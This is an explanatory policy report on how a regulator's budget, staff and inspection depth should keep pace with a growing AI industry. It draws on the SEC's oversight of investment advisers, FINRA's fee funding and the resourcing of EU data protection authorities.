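# How regulator capacity for AI should scale as the industry grows

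## What regulator capacity is and how it is paid for

A regulator is a public body that checks whether companies follow the law in some field, such as banking, medicines or personal data, and acts against those that do not. Regulator capacity is the money, staff, skills, tools and legal access it has for this work. Its workload is the number, size and complexity of the companies, products and incidents in its remit. Legislatures often set a regulator's budget one year at a time, while the industry grows as fast as the market allows, so a large gap can open between capacity and workload without anyone having decided that it should. Securities, drug and bank regulators have all had to deal with this problem. It is more acute for artificial intelligence (AI), because a leading developer's revenue can multiply within a year.

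Money is the easiest part of capacity to count, but a regulator can have money and still lack capacity. In 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed regulators of energy, water, transport and telecommunications, and its *Financial resources* covers the answers on funding from 57 of them. The OECD found that more than a quarter of regulators need the government's approval before they can hire new staff. One regulator was covering a permanent increase in its duties with supplementary grants, and the OECD warned that such temporary money can tie a regulator to temporary contracts, so that it keeps rehiring instead of building up skill. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, reviewed the budgets of 20 international bodies and cautioned against assuming that any of them would do better with more money. Sometimes the obstacle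 is a lack of political will, or a fear that sensitive information will leak.

### Coverage and inspection depth

Coverage is the share of regulated companies, or of their products, that the regulator examines in a year:

coverage = (inspectors × inspections per inspector per year) ÷ number of companies

Inspection depth is how thoroughly the regulator examines each one. Staff hours are the handiest measure of it, though technical skill and access count too: two engineers with a week inside a company's systems may learn more than ten generalists with a month of paperwork. Coverage and depth together determine the bill:

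budget needed = companies × coverage × hours per inspection × cost per hour

A hypothetical regulator oversees 100 companies with ten inspectors. Each inspector completes five inspections a year and spends 300 hours on each, so the regulator carries out 50 inspections a year and its coverage is 50%. An inspection hour costs $200, including salaries, travel, software and offices. The annual budget is therefore 100 × 0.5 × 300 × $200, or $3 million. In this example, the number of companies then grows 20% a year, the legislature raises the budget 3% a year, and the hourly cost stays the same.

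| Year | Companies | Budget | Coverage, if each inspection still takes 300 hours | Hours per inspection, if coverage stays at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $3.00m | 50% | 300 |
| 1 | 120 | $3.09m | 43% | 258 |
| 3 | 173 | $3.28m | 32% | 190 |
| 5 | 249 | $3.48m | 23% | 140 |

The last two columns are alternatives. After five years the regulator can inspect as thoroughly as before and reach 23% of companies, or it can keep reaching half of them and spend less than half as much time on each. This is because the inspection hours available per listed company fall from 150 a year to 70. At these growth rates, they halve about every four and a half years. The regulator can choose its targets better or buy tools that get more out of each hour, but it cannot keep both coverage and depth by rearranging its staff. Keeping both would take a budget of about $7.5 million in the fifth year.

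Even this is optimistic, because the hourly cost will rise too. If it rises 3% a year, as the budget does, higher pay and prices use up the whole budget increase. The regulator then carries out the same 50 inspections as at the start, its coverage falls to 20%, and it would need a budget nearer $8.7 million.

Workload growth of 20% a year is steep by the standards of older regulators, but their workloads can also outgrow their staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined this at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of US securities markets. GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) found that workload measures in the SEC's oversight areas had risen by between 60% and 264% over a decade, or very roughly 5% to 14% a year, while staffing in those areas had grown by between 9% and 166%. SEC and industry officials agreed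 that the agency was finding it harder to fulfil its mission.

### The growth of the AI industry

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its share-sale prospectus as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its revenue over the first nine months was $33.24 billion, thirteen times the $2.55 billion of a year earlier, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026). Its quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months before and some 20% below what the company had expected, according to a *Wall Street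 Journal* report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Its revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

These numbers are a poor measure of how much regulators have to do, partly because annualised revenue is an informal figure. A company typically takes its income over a quarter, a month or even a day and scales it up to twelve months, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does the calculation. In October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the company's figure at $50 billion, where earlier reports had suggested about $70 billion. A levy of 0.1% on annualised revenue would have raised $50 million or about $70 million, depending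 on which figure the regulator used.

Auditing revenue would remove that difficulty but leave others. Anthropic's price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports, while customers were using its models more. OpenAI's revenue was flat over two months when its new model, GPT-6.2, was on the market, but a new model gives inspectors more work whether or not it sells. OpenAI also earns money from advertising and cybersecurity products, and a dollar from either counts the same, although the cybersecurity products probably need closer inspection. A model that a company keeps for its own use brings in no revenue.

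Counting companies' employees, the companies themselves or the regulator's own staff also has problems. A company's number of employees is a weak guide to how many models it trains or how capable they are. The number of companies works tolerably well for a regulator that supervises thousands of similar firms, but Curl put the number of developers of the most capable AI models at only around 40. A regulator could examine every one of them each year and report 100% coverage, even as the companies grew many times over and its inspections became proportionally shallower. Depth of inspection is therefore the figure to watch for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The regulator's own staff numbers measure its capacity rather than its workload, and they leave out skill.

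Indicators of the SEC's workload rose at very different rates over the same ten years, which is a reason not to rely on any single measure. Counting models released, incidents reported and hours spent on past inspections would measure an AI regulator's workload more accurately. These counts would also be harder to write into a funding law than revenue or computing power, which has been growing fast as well.

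### Who pays, who sets the amount, and who can change it

Every law that funds a regulator determines who pays, who sets the amount, and who can change it. The term "industry-funded" describes only who pays, though people often use it as if it settled the other two as well.

An appropriation is money that a legislature grants to a public body, usually for a year. The simplest kind is a fixed appropriation, in which taxpayers provide the money and the legislature sets the amount, which it can change the next year. This arrangement does not tie the amount to the size of the industry.

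Under fee funding, regulated companies pay for the regulator through charges that laws also call levies or assessments. Some fees pay for a particular task, such as reviewing an application for a new pesticide. Many others are charged to a whole industry at regular intervals, and GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015) notes that these can give the regulator a stable income. The report also distinguishes the legal authority to charge a fee from the legal authority to spend the proceeds, since an agency can have the first without the second.

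Under compute-indexed funding, a formula makes the regulator's budget rise and fall with some measure of compute, the computing power that companies use to train or run AI models. Compute is often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Either taxpayers or companies can pay. Changing the formula would normally take a new law, although whoever measures compute also influences the budget.

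Indexing a budget differs from a pro rata assessment, which divides a regulator's costs among companies by a measure of size. Suppose a regulator costs $30 million a year and three developers use 50%, 30% and 20% of the compute. A pro rata assessment by compute charges them $15 million, $9 million and $6 million. If all three double their compute, their shares and bills stay the same, and the regulator still has $30 million. A budget indexed to compute would rise to $60 million. International bodies already use measures of activity to work out what members owe. Curl cites the International Maritime Organization, which uses the tonnage of each country's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization, which uses each member's share of trade to divide its budget, a method that does not make the budget grow when trade does.

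Mixed answers to the three questions are common. Among the 57 regulators in the OECD survey, half were funded by fees alone, 28% by the national budget alone and 22% by both. Of those with fee income, 43% set the fee level themselves, 45% proposed it to a parliament or government, and 12% had no direct part in the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023) compares US financial regulators, which vary just as much.

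| Regulator | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (US derivatives markets) | Taxpayers | Congress | Congress, every year |
| SEC (US securities markets) | Companies and exchanges, through fees | Congress; the SEC then adjusts its fees to match | Congress, every year |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (US national banks) | The banks | The Office | The Office; Congress only by amending the law |
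| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in 2023 | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank | The Bureau's director, up to a legal cap | The director, below the cap; Congress by amending the law |
| Commission for Regulation of Utilities (Ireland) | Energy and water companies | The Commission | The Commission, every year |
| An invented compute-indexed regulator | Taxpayers or AI developers | A formula | Whoever can amend the formula |

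The securities industry pays fees to the SEC, but Congress decides how much the SEC may spend. GAO reports that in 2001 the SEC collected about $2.1 billion in fees, nearly five times the $423 million Congress let it have. The rest was available to offset spending on other agencies and programmes in the same appropriations bill, even though the SEC was short of staff.

### Independence from whom

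A regulator is independent of industry if it can decide against the companies that fund it or may later employ its staff. It is politically independent if it can make decisions without a government or legislature threatening its budget. A funding rule that strengthens one kind of independence can weaken the other. In *Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?*, a pamphlet for the International Monetary Fund, Quintyn and Taylor (2004) argue that a regulator needs both. They say industry fees limit political interference but risk making the regulator dependent on the companies and inviting industry interference, so they want the agency and the government to set the fees jointly.

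In the United States, Congress can use an appropriations bill to require or forbid particular agency activities, including writing particular rules, or it can cut an agency's total budget to show displeasure, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Agencies that depend on general tax money also compete with each other for it. One annual bill funds more than two dozen independent agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Services and General Government (FSGG) FY2026 Appropriations* (2026), and legislators can move money from one agency in such a bill to another. Yearly budget decisions give politicians more chances to intervene than decisions every three years would, and 90% of the regulators in the OECD survey have their budgets decided yearly. For more than one in four, the budget authority can change the amount after approval without going back to the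 legislature.

Pressure from industry is less visible. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that agencies tend to respond to the best-organised interest groups, and for most regulators those are the companies they oversee. Economists call it capture when a regulator comes to treat the industry's interests as the public's. Quintyn and Taylor also point out that companies have most trouble paying fees in a crisis, when the regulator has most to do, and they recommend letting regulators build up reserves. According to the OECD, Latvia's utilities regulator keeps a reserve and returns anything above 25% of fee revenue to the companies as a discount.

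Quintyn and Taylor rank political independence first because many governments had a stake in their banks and a long record of interfering with supervisors. Those reasons are specific to banking, so the same order may not hold for AI. But in both fields it matters whether the payer can stop paying. Curl notes that the World Health Organization gets over 75% of its budget from voluntary contributions that donors can withdraw at any time. Some observers thought it declared the coronavirus emergency late for fear of upsetting China. A bank that dislikes an examiner's findings cannot stop paying a compulsory assessment, and neither could an AI developer.

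A funding law is only a partial guide to how a regulator behaves. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) compared how independent from politicians 16 European regulators were on paper and in practice, and found only a weak link, too weak to distinguish from chance. They treat the source of a regulator's budget as a sign of formal independence, and the adequacy of that budget as a sign of real independence from the companies it regulates. They do not explain why adequacy matters, but the likely reason is that a regulator that cannot afford its own experts and tests has to take a company's word for what its products do.

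## The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the growth of investment advisers

An investment adviser is a firm that clients pay to manage their money or advise them on investing it. Larger advisers, generally those managing more than $100 million, register with the SEC, whose examiners check their records, fees and treatment of clients. The SEC oversaw about 8,600 of these firms in 2004 and more than 15,900 in 2025. It also oversees brokers, investment funds, stock exchanges and others. Including advisers, it oversees more than 33,000 entities, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*. The SEC reports the share of advisers it examines each year, so readers can track its coverage through two decades of growth.

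### Fees that follow the appropriation

Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act, *Transaction fees* in the U.S. Code, sets a fee on sales of shares to cover the amount that Congress grants the SEC each year. Stock exchanges pay the fee on sales made on them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises brokers, pays it on sales that its members make elsewhere. Bond sales are exempt.

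The SEC sets the fee rate on share sales so that the fees it expects to collect equal its appropriation. If Congress grants $2 billion and investors sell $100 trillion of shares in a year, the rate is $20 per million dollars of sales. If sales then double and the appropriation does not change, the rate falls to $10 and the SEC still has $2 billion. The SEC must check its sales forecast by 1 March and reset the rate if the forecast looks wrong by 10% or more.

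Congress has since closed the gap that GAO found in 2001 between the fees the SEC collected and what it could spend. In 2002 Congress stopped the transaction fees from flowing into general revenue, and in 2010 it tied them to the SEC's appropriation. Since 2010 the law has also required the President to pass the SEC's own budget request to Congress unaltered. Legislators can therefore see what the agency thinks it needs, though they can ignore the request.

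Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, asked for $2.594 billion and 5,073 staff for fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. In his testimony, Gensler (2024) pointed out that the request would not add to the deficit because industry fees would offset it. Congress still held the agency's budget at the previous year's $2.149 billion, $445 million less than he had requested.

The fee is also poorly matched to the SEC's workload, because it raises whatever Congress has appropriated, while the number of examiners the SEC needs depends on how many advisers there are and how complex their work is. Advisers pay nothing to be examined. *Reforming the Section 31 Fee Framework* (2025), by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, sets out several alternatives, including a fee spread across all the asset classes the SEC regulates and a fee based on membership. Either would change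 who pays but would not increase the budget unless Congress also gave up some control over the amount. GAO found in 2002 that self-funding could affect oversight by Congress and the White House budget office, depending on how it was set up.

### Two decades of coverage

The first two rows below come from the SEC staff's *Study on Enhancing Investment Adviser Examinations* (2011), and most of the later rows come from the agency's budget documents. The staff numbers cover the whole SEC and come from GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026), except for the last, which is the SEC's request. Approximate examination numbers are the share of advisers examined multiplied by the number of advisers.

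| Fiscal year | Registered advisers | Advisers examined | Share examined | SEC staff, all divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8,581 | 1,543 | 18% | 3,759 (in 2005) |
| 2010 | 11,888 | 1,083 | 9% | 3,664 |
| 2014 | about 11,000 | about 1,100 | 10% | 3,996 |
| 2017 | about 12,000 | about 1,560 | 13% (forecast) | 4,672 |
| 2021 | about 15,000 | about 2,400 | 16% | 4,338 |
| 2023 | over 15,000 | 2,362 | 15% | 4,606 |
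| 2024 | about 15,900 | about 2,200 | 14% | 4,920 |
| 2026 | about 15,900 | about 1,750 | 11% (forecast) | 4,101 (request) |

Between 2004 and 2010, the number of advisers rose 39% and the assets they managed rose 59%, from $24.1 trillion to $38.3 trillion. Over the same period, the number of SEC staff who examined advisers fell from 477 to 460. The share of advisers examined each year halved, and at the 2010 rate the average adviser would be examined about once every eleven years.

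The small recovery by 2014 came mainly from a fall in the number of advisers the SEC had to cover. The SEC examined about as many advisers in 2014 as in 2010, but the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, had moved mid-sized advisers to state regulators. The number of examinations then more than doubled between 2014 and 2021, while the SEC's total staff grew by only 9%.

### Why a rising share did not mean catching up

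Part of the increase came from moving examiners from brokers to advisers. InvestmentNews' *SEC budget request could make it harder for agency to increase adviser examinations* reports that the SEC raised the number of adviser examiners by about 20% around the start of fiscal 2017, partly through such transfers, and left more broker examinations to FINRA. An agency can transfer its broker examiners only once, and Duane Thompson, a policy analyst at a training firm for advisers, thought at the time that the SEC might already be reaching a limit.

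A 20% increase in examiners is also far too small to explain a doubling of examinations. Unless the SEC reassigned many more people to this work in later years, each examiner must have completed roughly 80% more examinations than before. Better software and target selection could account for some of that increase. The rest probably came from shorter or narrower examinations.

The published figures cannot settle the point because the SEC's performance target counts the advisers examined, not the hours spent on them. There is good reason to be suspicious, though. Boujoukos, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers*, point out that a single-issue examination by correspondence counts as much in the statistics as a general examination on site. They are lawyers who defend advisers, so they see these examinations from the advisers' side. An agency with fewer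 staff could maintain its coverage figure by switching from on-site visits to correspondence, and nobody reading the figure would notice.

The average adviser has also become more work to examine. Average assets per firm rose from $3.2 billion in 2010 to around $9 billion in 2024, when the Investment Adviser Association counted about $145 trillion under management. Some of that growth came from rising share prices, which give examiners no extra work, but advisers have also moved into products that take longer to understand. Private Funds CFO's *SEC: Private funds' assets exceed banks'* reports that the number of private funds, which are open only to wealthy or institutional investors, rose 54% over five years to about 56,000. An examination as long as one in 2010 would now cover less of the average firm's business.

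The SEC's best-known failure was a lack of depth in its scrutiny of Bernard Madoff, who for decades took clients' money and invented the trades. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had examined Madoff's business three times and investigated it twice, but never thoroughly. Its staff did not independently verify that the trades had taken place. Statistics on how many firms the agency examined would still have counted those examinations as successes.

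Between 2019 and 2023, the SEC examined 15% or 16% of investment advisers each year. Because the number of advisers kept growing, it had to increase the number of examinations every year or two to maintain that share, and the firms it examined were also getting larger. The SEC could therefore report steady coverage and still tell Congress that it was short of resources.

### The departures of 2025

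The SEC then lost a large part of its staff in a few months. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to prepare for large staff cuts, and the SEC offered its employees early retirement and payments to leave. A separate government-wide programme let them resign and stay on paid leave until the end of September. GAO counted 871 departures in fiscal 2025, or 18% of the workforce. The voluntary programmes accounted for 599 of these, and the SEC told GAO that it had made no involuntary terminations in response to the President's orders.

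The Division of Examinations lost 150 of its 1,079 people, or 14%. The Division of Investment Management, which writes the rules for advisers and reviews their filings, lost 24%. A year earlier, Gensler had put the agency's attrition at around 3%. The SEC could not replace the people who left, because it had frozen hiring in fiscal 2024 for lack of money, and the President then froze hiring across the government.

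Headcount understates a loss like this if the most experienced people leave, and early retirement is aimed at them. GAO interviewed 61 SEC employees in May and June 2025, and 33 said that departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or specialist expertise with them. GAO did not choose the 61 to be representative, so the proportion may not hold for the whole agency.

The effect on coverage was quick. In May 2025 the SEC forecast that it would examine 12% of advisers that year and 11% in fiscal 2026, down from 14% in 2024. At 14%, an adviser can expect an examination about every seven years, and at 11% about every nine.

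### Reading the 2026 and 2027 budget requests

For fiscal 2026 the SEC asked Congress for $2.149 billion, the same amount as in the two previous years, but planned to reduce its staff to 4,101 full-time equivalents from 4,920 in 2024. Over those two years, pay and benefits would fall by $149 million, while spending on contracted services would rise by $114 million.

The clearest example is the Division of Examinations, whose budget would be $494.0 million, less than 1% below the 2024 figure, while its staff would fall 15%, from 1,135 to 965. Anyone looking only at the budget would miss that the division's coverage of advisers was heading for its lowest level in about a decade. The SEC also told Congress that it expected to need about $100 million less than it was asking for. It suggested the surplus could help pay for absorbing the body that oversees company auditors, if Congress decided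 on that merger.

By contrast, the following year's request, the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan*, published on 3 April 2026, was for 11% less money ($1.908 billion) and 3.8% more staff (4,177), according to CIO's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC*. The staff cut in CIO's headline is correct only in comparison with the years before the departures.

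Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026) gives the same number rounded, $1.9 billion, but Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026) gives $2.08 billion. The lower figure is probably new money and the higher one total spending. The SEC can keep unspent appropriations for later years, so it can spend more in a year than Congress grants for that year. The gap was smaller in its 2026 request, which sought $2.149 billion and planned spending of $2.174 billion. Bloomberg Law also compares its figure with $2.2 billion for 2025, which matches the SEC's spending that year, not its appropriation.

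The size of the proposed cut to examinations depends on the baseline. Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026) gives $468.5 million for the division in fiscal 2027, about 5% below the SEC's request for 2026. Bloomberg Law reports a fall of only $3 million because it starts from a later estimate of 2026 spending, which was probably lower since so many staff had left.

### The argument for a smaller programme

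The SEC's leadership disputes that a smaller staff means worse oversight. In June 2025 testimony, Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins, supported the flat budget, saying it reflected a return to the core mission Congress had given the agency (Atkins, 2025). He attributed the drop of 447 staff to early retirements and buyouts, and said the smaller workforce would leave about $100 million to spare.

The argument for risk-based examinations is that a regulator should focus on the firms that pose the most risk. When the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for fiscal 2027 in October 2026, it described a programme that reassesses risk throughout the year. Keith Cassidy, the director of its examinations division, said this would "deploy examination resources where they can have the greatest impact". There is a good case for this approach. If, hypothetically, 5% of advisers managed 80% of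 clients' money, examiners could cover most of the money by visiting only those firms, even though their coverage rate would look very low. A regulator that picked firms at random to keep its coverage rate up would do a worse job.

Examiners need information to know where the risk is, and much of it comes from examinations, so the SEC knows least about the advisers it has never examined. It has said it will keep prioritizing those firms, especially newly registered ones, but there are more of them each year and fewer staff to examine them. Jessica Magee, a defence lawyer at Holland & Knight, expects new advisers to wait longer for their first examination. She also doubts how far the analytics and AI tools in the SEC's plans can replace experienced staff. Boujoukos and colleagues expect large advisers to get as much attention as ever, but examiners to refer fewer cases for enforcement overall.

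Atkins has since moved some way towards the critics' view. He told senators in February 2026 that "we have gaps in different divisions" and that the SEC would fill them, as Gillison (2026) reported for Reuters.

### What happened when advisers changed regulator

It is hard to tell from the SEC's own figures whether thinner oversight harms clients, because so much else changes from year to year. The Dodd-Frank Act created something close to an experiment. Before the act, an adviser managing more than about $25 million to $30 million could come under the SEC. The act raised the threshold to $100 million, and by the middle of 2012 most of the firms in between had moved to their home states' securities regulators, while larger advisers stayed with the SEC.

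Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, used the larger advisers as a comparison group. They measured how often clients complained about each group before and after the move, and took the difference between the two changes as the effect of the new regulator. This excludes the effect of anything that affected all advisers alike, such as a fall in the stock market.

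Compared with advisers that stayed, those that moved became more likely to draw a complaint, by 30% to 40% of the average probability. If ten in every thousand advisers would normally draw a complaint in a given period, that means three or four more. The new complaints more often alleged that the adviser had put its own interests ahead of the client's. The increase was larger among advisers that had earlier complaints, were further from their regulator, faced less competition or had less educated clients.

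Complaints rose more in states whose regulators had fewer resources, which is the most useful result for the question of capacity. If the move itself had caused the increase, through confusion over new rules or new paperwork, the regulators' resources should not have mattered much.

The study does not measure what an extra SEC examiner achieves, because state regulators and the SEC differ in their powers, skills and willingness to bring cases as well as in their budgets. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, since clients miss some of it and complain about things that are not misconduct. The firms that moved were small, so the result may not apply to an adviser that manages $50 billion and has a large compliance department.

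The SEC was examining only around 9% of advisers a year shortly before the move, yet losing even that light oversight changed how advisers behaved. The threat of an SEC examination or lawsuit may deter misconduct at many more firms than the SEC examines. If so, a regulator's coverage can fall some way before the damage becomes visible, and the fall in examinations since 2024 may not affect complaints for years.

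### Three ways to pay for more examinations

Congress had asked for a remedy in the same act. Section 914 of Dodd-Frank told the SEC to review whether it needed more resources to examine advisers, and the staff study of 2011 was the answer. The staff concluded that the SEC was unlikely to have enough capacity to examine advisers often enough, either soon or in the longer term, and that it needed a source of money that would keep up with the industry. They gave Congress three options:

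- Let the SEC charge advisers user fees to pay for their own examinations.
- Authorise one or more self-regulatory organisations, which are industry-funded bodies under the SEC's supervision, to examine all registered advisers.
- Let FINRA examine the firms that are registered both as brokers and as advisers.

User fees would have linked the SEC's capacity to its workload most directly, because more advisers would have brought in more fees. The SEC would also have kept its existing examiners and its experience with adviser law. An industry-funded body would have taken the cost off the SEC's budget, but it would have had to be set up, and the SEC would have needed staff to supervise it. Using FINRA for firms registered as both brokers and advisers would have been quick, since FINRA already examined their brokerage business, but it would have left oversight of most advisers unchanged.

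Both of the broader options reached Congress as bills, but neither became law. In 2012 Spencer Bachus, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, introduced a bill that would have required advisers to join a self-regulatory organisation. Maxine Waters, a Democrat on the same committee, introduced another that would have let the SEC charge user fees, and reintroduced it in 2013.

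Advisers' trade groups opposed the Bachus bill, largely because they expected FINRA to oversee them. A Boston Consulting Group study they commissioned put the annual cost of an expanded SEC programme at $240 million to $270 million and that of a FINRA programme at $550 million to $610 million. The groups had an interest in the result, but the basic logic is sound because a second organisation duplicates management and systems and needs its own supervisor.

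Later, Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC from 2013 to 2017, wanted to require advisers to hire outside firms to review their compliance, but the agency never proposed a rule. The SEC kept its existing system for overseeing advisers and reassigned examiners from brokers to make up part of the shortfall. The CFTC, which regulates derivatives markets, has similarly struggled with Congress, which it asked again in 2026 for permission to fund itself with transaction fees. Roll Call notes that the idea has not persuaded lawmakers in the past.

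### Brokers under FINRA

FINRA, a private non-profit, regulates brokers, who buy and sell securities for customers. It is the kind of regulator that the Bachus bill would have given advisers, and some proposals for an industry-funded AI oversight body use it as their model. Almost every firm that deals in securities with the American public has to belong to FINRA, and members fund it through charges on their revenue, number of registered staff and trading. FINRA proposes the fees itself and files them with the SEC, which can suspend a change it objects to. In 2020 FINRA filed increases meant to bring in about $225 million more a year by 2024, and the SEC let them take effect. This process is much easier than the SEC's annual negotiation with Congress.

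FINRA examines every member at least once every four years, and the riskiest ones as often as every year. According to the SEC, between 43% and 53% of brokers were examined each year from 2019 to 2024, compared with 14% to 16% of advisers.

The share for brokers in that comparison appears to include FINRA's examinations as well as the SEC's own. Private Funds CFO reports that the SEC examined 344 brokers in fiscal 2023, which is about a tenth of the 3,300 or so in business. The reported share that year was 49%, and FINRA's examinations presumably account for the difference. So the SEC alone examines a smaller share of brokers than of advisers, and brokers are examined frequently because they have two regulators, one of which, FINRA, can raise its own income.

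There are nearly five times as many advisers as brokers, and the number of advisers has been rising. Brokers often hold customers' cash and securities, so much of a broker examination consists of checking balances and capital against detailed rules. An adviser owes clients a duty of loyalty and care, and working out whether a firm has honoured it can take more time and judgement, so examining the same share of each group would not mean examining both in equal depth.

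The higher rate also does not prove that industry funding produces better oversight. FINRA's members fund it and elect some of its governors, which gives it reasons to go easy on them that the SEC does not have. As a safeguard, the SEC examines FINRA and can overrule it, but Congress has not allowed the SEC's own budget to grow.

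## European data protection authorities

Congress can legally leave the SEC short of examiners, but governments in the European Union have less freedom, at least on paper, because the law requires them to give their data protection authorities enough money and staff. These authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. They handle complaints from the public, investigate companies and public bodies, and can impose fines. Taxpayers fund them through yearly national budgets, so their experience tests whether a legal duty can make capacity keep up with workload.

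### The duty to provide resources

Article 52(4) of the GDPR requires every member state to give its authority the "human, technical and financial resources" it needs to work effectively and to cooperate with authorities in other countries. Under Article 52(6), the authority must have a separate, public annual budget, and the state's financial control must not affect its independence.

Neither provision sets an amount or a formula, or links funding to the complaints an authority receives or the size of the industry it oversees, so a government can argue that almost any budget is enough. The European Commission can take a state to the Court of Justice for breaching the duty, but judges would struggle to decide whether an authority needs €5 million or €7 million. The Court ruled against Germany in 2010, Austria in 2012 and Hungary in 2014 under an earlier directive, but those cases concerned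 the authorities' independence from government, which is easier to assess.

In most member states, the authority sends its budget request to the justice ministry or another ministry, which may be able to reduce it, according to *GDPR in practice* (2024), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). In one country that ministry also ran large databases of personal data, so the authority depended for funding on a body it was supposed to supervise. Two authorities waited about two years for their annual allocations. In four countries, budget officials refused an increase, saying that the authority's functions had not changed. Complaints can double while an authority's functions stay the same, so officials who look only at functions will miss the growth.

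The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, reports in *5 years* (2023) that the combined budgets of authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway rose from €167.1 million in 2016 to €337.6 million in 2022. Growth was fastest in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, at 20%. It had slowed to 2% by 2021 before recovering to 12% in 2022. Governments seem to have funded the new law in one large step, with less regard for how the workload would change afterwards. Ten national authorities still had less than €2 million a year.

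An authority's first budget also affects the later ones. Since 2018, Isabelle Vereecken has headed the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities coordinate. In the EDPB's annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action*, she advises her younger self to "start bigger, in particular with staff budget requests". She had asked for too little, and the secretariat's staffing no longer matched its work.

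### What the authorities gave up

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 representatives of data protection authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023, according to its *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*. Interviewees in only six countries thought their authority had enough staff for its mandatory work. In a 2023 survey by the European Data Protection Board, 20 authorities called their funding insufficient and 23 said they had too few staff.

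The most common worry was complaints. The GDPR obliges an authority to deal with every complaint, including trivial ones, and one interviewee reported an 80% rise in two years. Many authorities had backlogs, and in two cases interviewees said that they could not meet the obligation at all. Investigations and advice to lawmakers are easier to postpone, so those are what the authorities cut. Interviewees described several kinds of work that had shrunk or stopped:

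- investigations that the authority starts itself, without a complaint;
- advice to legislators, companies and the public;
- campaigns to tell people about their rights;
- cases and working groups shared with other countries' authorities;
- in two countries, inspections outside the capital, because travel cost too much.

If complaints use up all of a data protection authority's staff time, the public decides which companies it examines, and people can complain only about what they notice. Someone may notice an unwanted marketing email but is much less likely to notice that a company has built a profile from their location data. An authority that no longer opens its own investigations will tend to miss that kind of problem, even if it closes a record number of cases.

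Authorities also lost staff. Interviewees from at least eight authorities said that IT specialists, once trained, left for better-paid private jobs. One authority's complaints and investigations unit had only two people with more than six years' service. National pay rules stopped some authorities from offering higher salaries, and a larger budget would not have changed that.

The interviewees had an interest in saying they needed more money, and FRA did not audit their accounts. At two authorities, legal officers said they could not open certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. But the claims about abandoned work are specific and come from many countries with very different budgets.

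The authorities' workload has kept growing. The *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, found that organisations reported an average of 443 data breaches a day in the year to January 2026, up 22% from a year earlier.

### Ireland

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the main GDPR supervisor of Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok. The commission's budget rose from less than €5 million in 2016 to €23 million in 2022, according to ICCL, and to €29.12 million in 2025. The figures below come mainly from the commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

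| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | about €28.1m | €29.12m | +4% |
| Staff at the end of the year | 251 | 295 | +18% |
| New cases | 11,091 | 16,160 | +45% |
| Cases concluded | 10,510 | 11,734 | +12% |
| Fines imposed | €652m | €531m | −19% |

New cases, which include requests for advice as well as complaints, exceeded concluded ones by about 600 in 2024 and about 4,400 in 2025. The commission attributes part of the surge to people using AI to write their complaints, which has also made the complaints longer and more complicated. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that the commissioners have asked the public to "submit something short and to the point". AI has made it easier to complain, but the commission still has to deal with each complaint, and it cannot hire 45% more people in a year.

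In July 2025 the commission asked the government for €39.8 million for 2026, over a third more than it was spending. It pointed out that the European Commission had 270 staff and €55 million to enforce one platform law, the Digital Services Act, while its own 280 staff had €29.4 million for all their work. It also expected much more work from new EU laws, including the AI Act. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025), which is based on the correspondence, reports that the government granted about €3 million extra. The justice minister had promised the commission "the resources it needs, subject to budgetary considerations", a condition that does not appear in Article 52(4).

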